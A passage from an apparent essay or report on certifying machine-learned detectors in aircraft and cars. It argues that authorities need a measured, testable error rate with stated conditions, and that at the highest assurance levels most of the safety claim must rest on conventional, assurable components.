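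This argument is strong against a number without stated conditions or one far beyond the reach of tests, but much weaker against a rate of 2 in 100,000 landings for a named set of airports and weather conditions, which a manufacturer could test and an authority could reject. Without a rate for the detector, nobody can calculate whether the aircraft or car meets its limit, because the calculation for the rest of the system starts from the errors the detector passes on. At levels C and D, authorities could therefore reasonably ask for a measured rate and the number of independent trials behind it, in addition to a sound process. At levels A and B, the rate would have to come mainly from non-learned components that engineers can assure, and the learned component's test results could support only a small part of the claim.
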